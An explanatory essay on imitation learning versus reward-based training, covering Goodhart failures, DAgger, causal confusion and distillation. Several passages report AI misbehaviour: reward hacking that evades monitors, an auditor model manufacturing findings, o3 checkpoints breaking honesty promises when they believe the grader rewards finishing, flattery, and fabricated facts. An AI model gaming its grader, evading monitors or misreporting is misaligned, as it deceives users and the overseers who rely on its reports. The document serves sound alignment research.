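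Training on the proxy also served the goal well enough until the model reached the limit of what it could do. Karwowski and colleagues treat the proxy and the true reward as directions, and prove that a developer who can bound the angle between them can stop training before the true reward falls, though training may stop earlier than it needed to. Imitation, by contrast, gives training a fixed point to reach. If a human writer puts half a unit of accuracy and half a unit of polish into each report, training moves the model to those same amounts and stops there.

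Those experiments used older models and small decision problems, but the trouble has persisted. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a yes-or-no reward on target models with a planted hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

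Rosu and Wang then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target and decide which held up better. They also had to include targets with nothing planted, to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving over three passes through the training data. So a better reward can at least delay the fall, though three passes are too few to show that it prevents it.

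Leading models still exhibit reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could remove even hacks that the monitor had not detected.

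### Why imitators are predictable

A good imitator is also easy to forecast. Even someone who can't write a good fundraising letter can, after reading many, predict roughly what a model trained on such letters will write, including how long its letters will be and how often they will flatter the reader. The theorem behind this is that two forecasters' predictions converge if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability, see the same growing record, and agree on which outcomes are possible. Here the forecasters are the model and the person overseeing it.

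Some kinds of fine-tuning preserve this predictability. Suppose developers want only polite letters, so they rule out impolite ones and add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is smallest when the polite letters keep their original relative frequencies. If people's polite letters tend to be long, the model's will too.

Problems arise when developers tune the model to control something it would not normally control, such as whether the reader donates. If one in 10,000 of the model's letters is a threat before tuning, threats always work, and ordinary letters work 2 per cent of the time, then threats make up about 0.5 per cent of successful letters. But if developers use a reward that rules out any failure, the tuned model will write only threats, because only threats always work. An overseer might have expected it to write them only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

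Softer rewards give results in between. Let s be a letter's chance of success and β the weight on the KL penalty. The best policy then gives each letter a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(s/β)

About 0.03 per cent of the letters are threats when β = 1, compared with about 64 per cent when β = 0.1. The overseer's forecast from human letters was reasonable, but it failed because the tuning searched for whatever earned reward. This is extremal failure, which appears once developers add a reward to an imitator.

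The theorem is only modestly reassuring in practice. It doesn't establish how much data is needed for convergence, and forecasts of common features could become accurate long before forecasts of rare and dangerous ones. It also covers only outputs, so an overseer could forecast every letter correctly and know nothing about how the model composed it.

Other training signals tend to fail in different ways. Human approval encourages flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. An automatic checker, such as software tests, rewards anything that passes, including cheating. When the judge is another language model, the trained model can learn to oversell its work, as Rosu and Wang's auditor did. In all these cases, the grader is a proxy for what people want, and the model learns to produce outputs that the grader overrates.

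Pure imitation tends to reproduce human faults instead. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no reinforcement learning, professed love to a journalist in 2023 and urged him to leave his wife. People have written plenty of text like that. If the chatbot was matching such text, its training score measured the match correctly, and the developers' mistake was in what they gave it to copy. The evidence for this pattern of faults is a handful of well-known cases, and the pattern is less clear in current models because developers combine several training signals.

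### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that pleases the grader earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind cannot distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what models believe about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

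To change the beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents that present the grader's preferences as fact. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise that it was being tested. The documents describe only what the grader and others prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply copy that behaviour.

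Early attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time and didn't work. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a style f and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is the difference

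R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the copy uses f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

They then tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run for OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership favours honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

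| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, while choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

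The late checkpoint's honesty evidently depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. It is unclear how general this is, because the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others and these checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's project for a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

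Reward hacking and reward-seeking can also occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that spins in circles because this earns a high reward. It hacks its reward without having any concept of reward. Meinke's opposite case is a coding model that could cheat on its tests but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. The boat is a plain Goodhart failure. The coding model scores well and does good work, but for the wrong reason. Training can't correct that reason, because there is no bad output to penalise.

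Pleasing the grader is only one of the motives that could produce the rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training would favour about equally, without singling out reward-seeking. Redwood Research also thinks it is far from certain that any of them will arise, since some training techniques could make good motives score nearly as well.

### What varied training favours

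If several motives earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

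Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training updates evenly among 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps on only one kind gets about 1,000 updates of practice. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. Reward-seeking, meaning working out what the grader rewards, can help on every kind, so it gets practice throughout. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

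This complicates the case for broad data, because broad data works against narrow substitutes for the desired behaviour, and pleasing the grader isn't narrow. Training discourages that strategy only if the developer's grader penalises it. Where the grader makes mistakes, pleasing it earns more reward than serving the user does. Serving the user is also a general strategy, so variety in the data alone shouldn't favour either. The accuracy of the grader and the model's earlier training probably matter more.

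Earlier training can matter even when the grader makes no mistakes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the tendencies a model starts with can grow during reinforcement learning, in what Geodesic calls rich-get-richer dynamics. Suppose a model solves a task by method A half the time and by method B a tenth of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6. In the standard update, the number that sets each option's probability changes in proportion to

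p × (r − 0.6)

where p is the option's current probability and r is its reward. That gives 0.20 for method A and 0.04 for method B. One full-sized step takes the ratio between them from 5 to 1 to about 5.9 to 1, although the reward is indifferent between them. If method A is pleasing the grader and method B is serving the user, training has made the wrong motive more dominant without any fault in the reward.

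### Which claims need Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law supports the claim that optimising a reward can make a model worse at what people want while its score goes up. There is good evidence of this for reward models, automatic checkers and AI judges. The law gives much less support to the case against imitation. It explains overfitting to a short record, and cases where developers train a model directly on something that used to be a sign of the process, such as an explanation of how to add.

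The objection's central claim is that a model can match the outputs and lack the process. This claim rests on underdetermination alone, and would be true even of models that nobody had optimised. The late o3 checkpoint involves both underdetermination and Goodhart's law. Underdetermination explains why ordinary training could not distinguish serving the developer from pleasing the grader, and a Goodhart failure follows when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

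The usual defences against Goodhart failures are to stop training early, penalise divergence from the original model, or improve the reward model. These help when the desired quantity falls as the score rises. But stopping early doesn't distinguish a carrying program from a switching program, and penalising divergence doesn't help if the original model already had the wrong process.

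## What happens when exact copying is out of reach

Imitation leaves nothing to exploit only if the model can match its demonstrator exactly, and many models can't. A robot arm may be slower than a human hand, a network may be too small, or there may be too few demonstrations. Training then selects among imperfect copies, and the one that scores highest may be useless or may fail once it acts on its own.

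### A robot that stacks blocks slowly

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses a "copycat", a machine that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, which would rule out most catastrophes. (Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a related safety case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.) But Christiano argues that this guarantee no longer holds when the machine can't match the user.

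Suppose a person is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95 per cent of trials the person succeeds in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can succeed only by taking 10 seconds, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. If the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly, then

KL(robot‖human) = f × log( f / 0.05 ) + (1 − f) × log( (1 − f) / 0 )

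The zero is there because the person never stacks the blocks slowly, and it makes the divergence infinite for any robot that ever succeeds. If the robot always fails, the second term vanishes and the divergence is log 20, about 3.0, which makes always failing the best available imitation by this measure.

Ordinary likelihood training reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(human‖robot). This contains the term 0.95 × log(0.95/0), because the robot never stacks the blocks quickly, so it is infinite for every robot policy and can't be used to rank them. Giving the robot a one-in-a-million chance of a fast stack makes the divergence finite, but training then favours a robot that otherwise always fails, with a divergence of 12.93, over one that fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, with 13.08. Slow stacks never appear in the human data, so giving them probability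 only leaves less for failures, which do appear.

Some measures penalise the useful robot less. One is how often a judge who watches a single trial, equally likely to be by the robot or the person, can correctly guess which it was. The judge can be right 97.5 per cent of the time against either the robot that always fails or the one that fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. But the judge can be right every time against the robot people would most like to have, which stacks the blocks slowly on every trial.

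The direction of the divergence matters outside this example. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes how developers penalise KL(proposed policy‖base policy) to keep a language model close to its base model during reinforcement learning. The penalty is heaviest on outputs the base model would almost never produce, including good ones.

The example treats a whole trial as one action, whereas behaviour cloning usually scores each small movement separately. A cloned robot would probably attempt the person's fast movements and drop the blocks, so it would still fail, but for a different reason. A language model can output any text, so it has no physical limit like the robot's slow arm, but it may be unable to work out which text a skilled writer would produce.

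### Making the demonstrator easier to copy

Developers could replace the measure of resemblance with an objective to maximise. They could infer the person's goal and train the robot to achieve it, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A robot that stacks slowly would then score well. Christiano considers this approach sensible, but it brings back the problems of maximisation, including graders that overrate bad work.

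Another option is to change who demonstrates. A person could demonstrate by operating the robot's arm by remote control. This would put slow stacks into the data if the motors limit the robot. It would not help if the robot's perception is the limit, because the person would still stack quickly. Christiano also suggests demonstrations by a person working with AI assistants, for tasks that people do badly on their own.

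Christiano's most developed proposal, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to become easier to imitate. He describes a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, an AI system learning the task, and Eva, another AI system that looks at a piece of work and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. Training rewards Eva for guessing correctly and Arthur for being mistaken for Hugh.

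Eva would soon learn that whoever stacks the blocks quickly is Hugh, so Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Since Hugh never fails, Eva could then identify Arthur by its failures, and Arthur could pass as Hugh only by stacking the blocks slowly too. Hugh would therefore demonstrate the useful behaviour without anyone having to write a reward for it.

The method can only teach what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, the tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Christiano expects to need a further procedure to extend the intersection to Arthur's full abilities, and is unsure how often that would work.

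In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares the game with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which has a learner and a classifier but no human who adjusts their behaviour. Suppose human players of a video game sometimes collect a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human score by other means. Under meeting halfway, the human expert finds out that the classifier relies on stars and stops collecting them.

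That is easy when the classifier adds up a few measured features, because the expert can read the weights. If the classifier, Eva, is a large network, it would have to explain its judgements to the expert or give detailed feedback. The expert may also be unable to move as the machine does, although an assistant that carries out commands such as "move to point X" could help. Christiano adds that Eva and Arthur need to stay roughly equal in ability during training. He also notes that the procedure takes a lot of human labour unless developers run it on only a small sample of decisions.

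### How small errors add up

An imitator can also start close to the demonstrator and drift away. Its actions change what it sees next, whereas in ordinary prediction a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. A car that steers slightly too far left ends up further left than the human driver ever was, so the recordings of the driver contain no example of getting back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

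To see why, take a task with T steps and a cloned policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that errs with probability at most ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would reach. Each step that goes wrong costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε, and then costs T − t + 1. Adding over all the steps gives at most

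ε × ( T + (T − 1) + … + 1 ) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is on the order of εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy loses about 5 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the loss to about 19.

In many tasks, mistakes do less damage than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road u may be a few steps, while beside a cliff it can be nearly T, the length of the task. They prove that a policy loses at most uTε if it errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to. If u is small, the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length.

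Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a way to get a low error rate in those situations. Developers first train a policy on the expert's own runs, then let the policy act, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies loses at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof needs a suitable loss function, and the guarantee is useful only if some available policy does well on all that data.

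Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of data collection, each about one lap long, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no example of what to do when touching one. DAgger collected those examples, and the player learned to get free. In a handwriting task, where each guess affected only a small part of the next input, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

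DAgger therefore helps with underdetermination as well as drift, because it adds cases in which a substitute for the expert's policy goes wrong. But it adds only cases that some version of the learner runs into during training. It also needs an expert who can say what to do in situations they would never have got into, which can be expensive and, with real cars, dangerous.

### When longer tasks make imitation worse

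Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning with the usual logarithmic loss can do much better than the quadratic bound, which for years had led researchers to expect trouble from cloning. They compare whole runs. The imitator and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. If the total reward for a run is at most R, a disagreement can reduce that reward by at most R, however early it comes.

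For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the clone falls short of the expert by at most

8R × log( 2M / δ ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated runs and M is the number of policies the learner could represent. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 per cent of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to length, which is still better than quadratic growth.

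This is consistent with the older bound, which starts from a given error rate per step, at which a longer run is more likely to contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake, and logarithmic loss keeps that share low under two conditions. The first is that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise M grows with the length of the task. The second is that one of the M policies matches the expert exactly.

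The second condition rules out, by assumption, the difficulty in the block-stacking example. If even the best available policy errs at a rate of ε per step, cloning that minimises only the number of wrong actions can lose on the order of RTε, so the loss again grows with length. Foster and colleagues recover a bound without T if the best policy's runs are close enough to the expert's by a strict measure. The block-stacking robot doesn't meet this requirement either, because the measure is infinite for a policy that can never do what the expert usually does.

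They also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on plain cloning for every set of policies. Interaction can still help a great deal in particular cases, such as a two-step task they construct in which the expert's first action is very complicated to copy, but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn the correction without learning to copy the first action, while a cloning method has to learn the first action.

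In experiments with a walking stick figure and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a language task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert. The clones had the same architecture as the experts, so exact copying was always possible in principle.

The theory also assumes that actions are separate options, such as tokens or buttons. A driver's steering angle can take any value. An imitator may come within a thousandth of a degree of it but will almost never match it exactly, so nearly every run contains a disagreement. The result then depends on whether small errors shrink or grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially.

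In a simplified version of their argument, x is a vehicle's distance from its path. At each step the distance becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the steering correction. The expert knows which rule the vehicle follows, but the imitator isn't told. The expert stays on the path throughout, so the recordings show only x = 0 and u = 0, which fit both rules. If the imitator learns to steer by u = kx, each step multiplies its distance from the path by k + 1.1 under the first rule or k − 1.1 under the second. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. Under that rule, an error of 0.001 grows to about 14 or more in 100 steps.

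That vehicle is unstable even when nobody steers. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. More surprisingly, they prove that errors can also grow exponentially in stable systems, where deviations would die away if the imitator did nothing. If the imitator is smooth and has little or no randomness, its errors when it acts can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows like 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. In a simulation of a stable system, every learned policy that chose one action at a time did worse than random actions. The clone's errors when it acted also rose during training while its errors on held-back demonstrations fell, so a developer who relied on the held-back test would have thought it was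 improving.

Roboticists already use several techniques that can avoid the worst of this. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once without observing their effects in between. Another is to collect demonstrations that spread out around the path, for example by disturbing the expert slightly, so that the recordings include corrections. Exponential growth is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking figure has continuous actions too, and its losses did not grow with length.

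Language models choose among separate tokens, so the more favourable theory fits them better. But a model probably can't exactly represent everyone who wrote its training text, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to language models.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A model that responds to the right things can still drift after small slips. An imitator can also predict the expert almost perfectly while responding to the wrong things. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives well, because it has to respond to pedestrians instead.

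A policy can match a driver's recorded braking closely by relying only on the brake light. Suppose 1,000 frames of video include five stops, each with the brake on for 20 frames, and each frame shows the light as the previous action left it. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong in only two frames per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right in 99 per cent of frames. On the road it never brakes, because the light won't come on until it does. Testing on held-back recordings doesn't expose the fault, because the light follows the driver's braking in those too.

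The switching program fitted its training data perfectly, but here the data contain some evidence against the substitute, because the light gives the wrong answer at the start of each stop. If detecting pedestrians is much harder to learn than reading a light, it may take a great many stops before training favours detecting pedestrians.

Experiments by De Haan and colleagues fit that account. They used five standard control tasks and video games, and gave some imitators an extra input that showed the previous action. In the video games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators predicted expert actions held back from training almost perfectly. Those without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra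 input predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but played the game worse.

They also cite results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, where some imitators could see the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error on held-back data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
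| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The imitators with more information predicted the driver's actions better but drove worse, though the collision counts varied widely. The recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, which usually predicts what they will do next.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network to imitate the expert while randomly hiding different sets of inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible set. With 30 inputs there are about a billion sets. They then run some of these policies, record each one's reward, and use regression to estimate which inputs help. Alternatively, they ask the expert how to act in the situations where the policies' actions differ most.

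Running the policies for a few dozen trials closed most of the gap on the two simpler control tasks. In two of the three video games, this version matched an imitator that had never had the misleading input. Asking the expert beat DAgger on the simpler tasks with far fewer questions, but it was ineffective on the video games. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world, so for images the researchers first had to train another network to produce them. Besides the recordings, both versions need either a reward or an expert who answers questions.

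Finding the right inputs rules out substitute processes that use the wrong ones, and it can do so without anyone interpreting the network. It does not determine the whole process, however. The Clock and Pizza networks responded to the same two numbers but combined them differently.

Later work mostly looks for less demanding ways to do this. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that repeat their previous action. Knowing in advance which input is misleading simplifies the problem, and the method needs only recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the situation in which each run starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides an input that the expert relies on, but they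 tested it on only two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human demonstrators' gaze to direct the imitator's attention to the places they looked at. It is unusual in training on evidence about the demonstrators' process as well as their actions.

Replacing demonstrations with ratings doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models trained on human preferences picked up misleading features, even with many comparisons.

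*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each of these failures has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is still to query the expert during training, as DAgger does, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

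## Copying the answers and reasoning of stronger models

A model can also learn from a stronger AI model, which can answer far more questions than a human expert has time for. Developers call this distillation, the stronger model the teacher, and the weaker one the student. In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output. Companies that sell access to a model usually supply only the text it produces, so developers who imitate it have to train on written examples, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

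### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

By early 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers estimated that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) checked such claims on new imitations of ChatGPT, made by fine-tuning open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

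About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On tests with known answers, however, training on the conversations did not improve the base models' scores for factual questions, exam questions or programming, and sometimes lowered them. The 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after this training. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent.

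The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, asked again, 83 per cent. With training, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law again, since training had produced a sign of knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

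The study is less critical of distillation than its title suggests. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to some 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, closing more than half the gap with ChatGPT. Larger base models also made better copies. The researchers concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use the knowledge it already has, and that the conversations were far too few to teach it what ChatGPT had learned in pre-training. Imitating ChatGPT's style did have a benefit, as it made the copies less likely to write toxic text.

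### Training on facts the student does not know

Training a student model to imitate a teacher that knows more may also teach it to make facts up. The researchers Leo Gao and John Schulman suggested that a model will learn to do this if it is trained to state facts it doesn't know. Suppose the teacher correctly names the county where a small town lies, and the student finds 20 counties equally plausible. If the student guesses, it gives the teacher's answer a probability of 5 per cent, for a loss of 3.0. If it says "I don't know" nine times out of ten and guesses otherwise, the probability drops to 0.5 per cent and the loss rises to 5.3. Imitation therefore penalises the student for admitting ignorance when the teacher knows the answer.

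Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They first asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, to find out which answers it could already give. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and as highly known if its most probable answer was right with every prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

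The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on held-back questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known questions correctly at the early stop, but only 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Training only on highly known facts barely changed the score (98.7 to 98.4 per cent). The harm also extended to kinds of question not in the training data, and Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

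They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a data set where half the facts were unknown, the ordinary model answered everything and got 43 per cent right when training was stopped early. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 59 per cent of the questions and got 62 per cent of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent, but wrong ones fell from 57 to about 22 per cent. However, the developer has to find out what the student knows before writing the examples.

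Later work casts doubt on whether a habit of making things up is the main cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in other models, with a loss of about 15 points on facts the model had known. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both sets train the model to answer questions whose answers it can't know, so the habit should develop either way. With a million facts, the model lost 39 points on real places when the invented names were realistic, and at most 4 when they were random identifiers.

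Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts mostly damages a network's knowledge of old ones that it represents in a similar way. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. They penalised KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model, which reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts.

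This probably explains most of the forgetting, but it doesn't settle Gao and Schulman's worry. The experiment covered only questions that the model used to get right, so it cannot show whether the training also made the model more likely to guess about things it never knew. The success of the "I don't know" labels suggests that fine-tuning affects how likely a model is to guess.

### Copying the teacher's reasoning

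Distillation worked much better once student models could copy reasoning as well as answers. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and a required format but not the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek later fine-tuned smaller open models, without any reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples generated with the finished R1.

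| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| 1.5-billion-weight student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32-billion-weight student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same size, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Style cannot explain these gains, because the tests are scored on correct answers. The 32-billion-weight student also did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned more from copying a good reasoner than the other model did from trial and error. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, perhaps because it had less knowledge to reason with. These models are old now, but their results show that the failures of 2023 did not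 reflect a general limit on distillation.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, examined which parts of the reasoning a student model needs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model, on 4,618 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with the examples damaged in various ways and averaged each student's scores over four mathematics tests.

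| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

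Training on wrong answers and garbled arithmetic did little harm until every digit was random, at which point the student presumably learned to write random digits itself. Disrupting the order and connection of the steps removed the whole benefit of training or left the student worse than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content. The experiments don't entirely separate the two, since putting a step about counting into a geometry proof also changes the content, and a solution with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps.

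Some students trained on damaged examples imitated the style of reasoning without gaining its benefit. A student trained on examples with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower. Students trained on shuffled steps began more than 92 per cent of their answers with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider.

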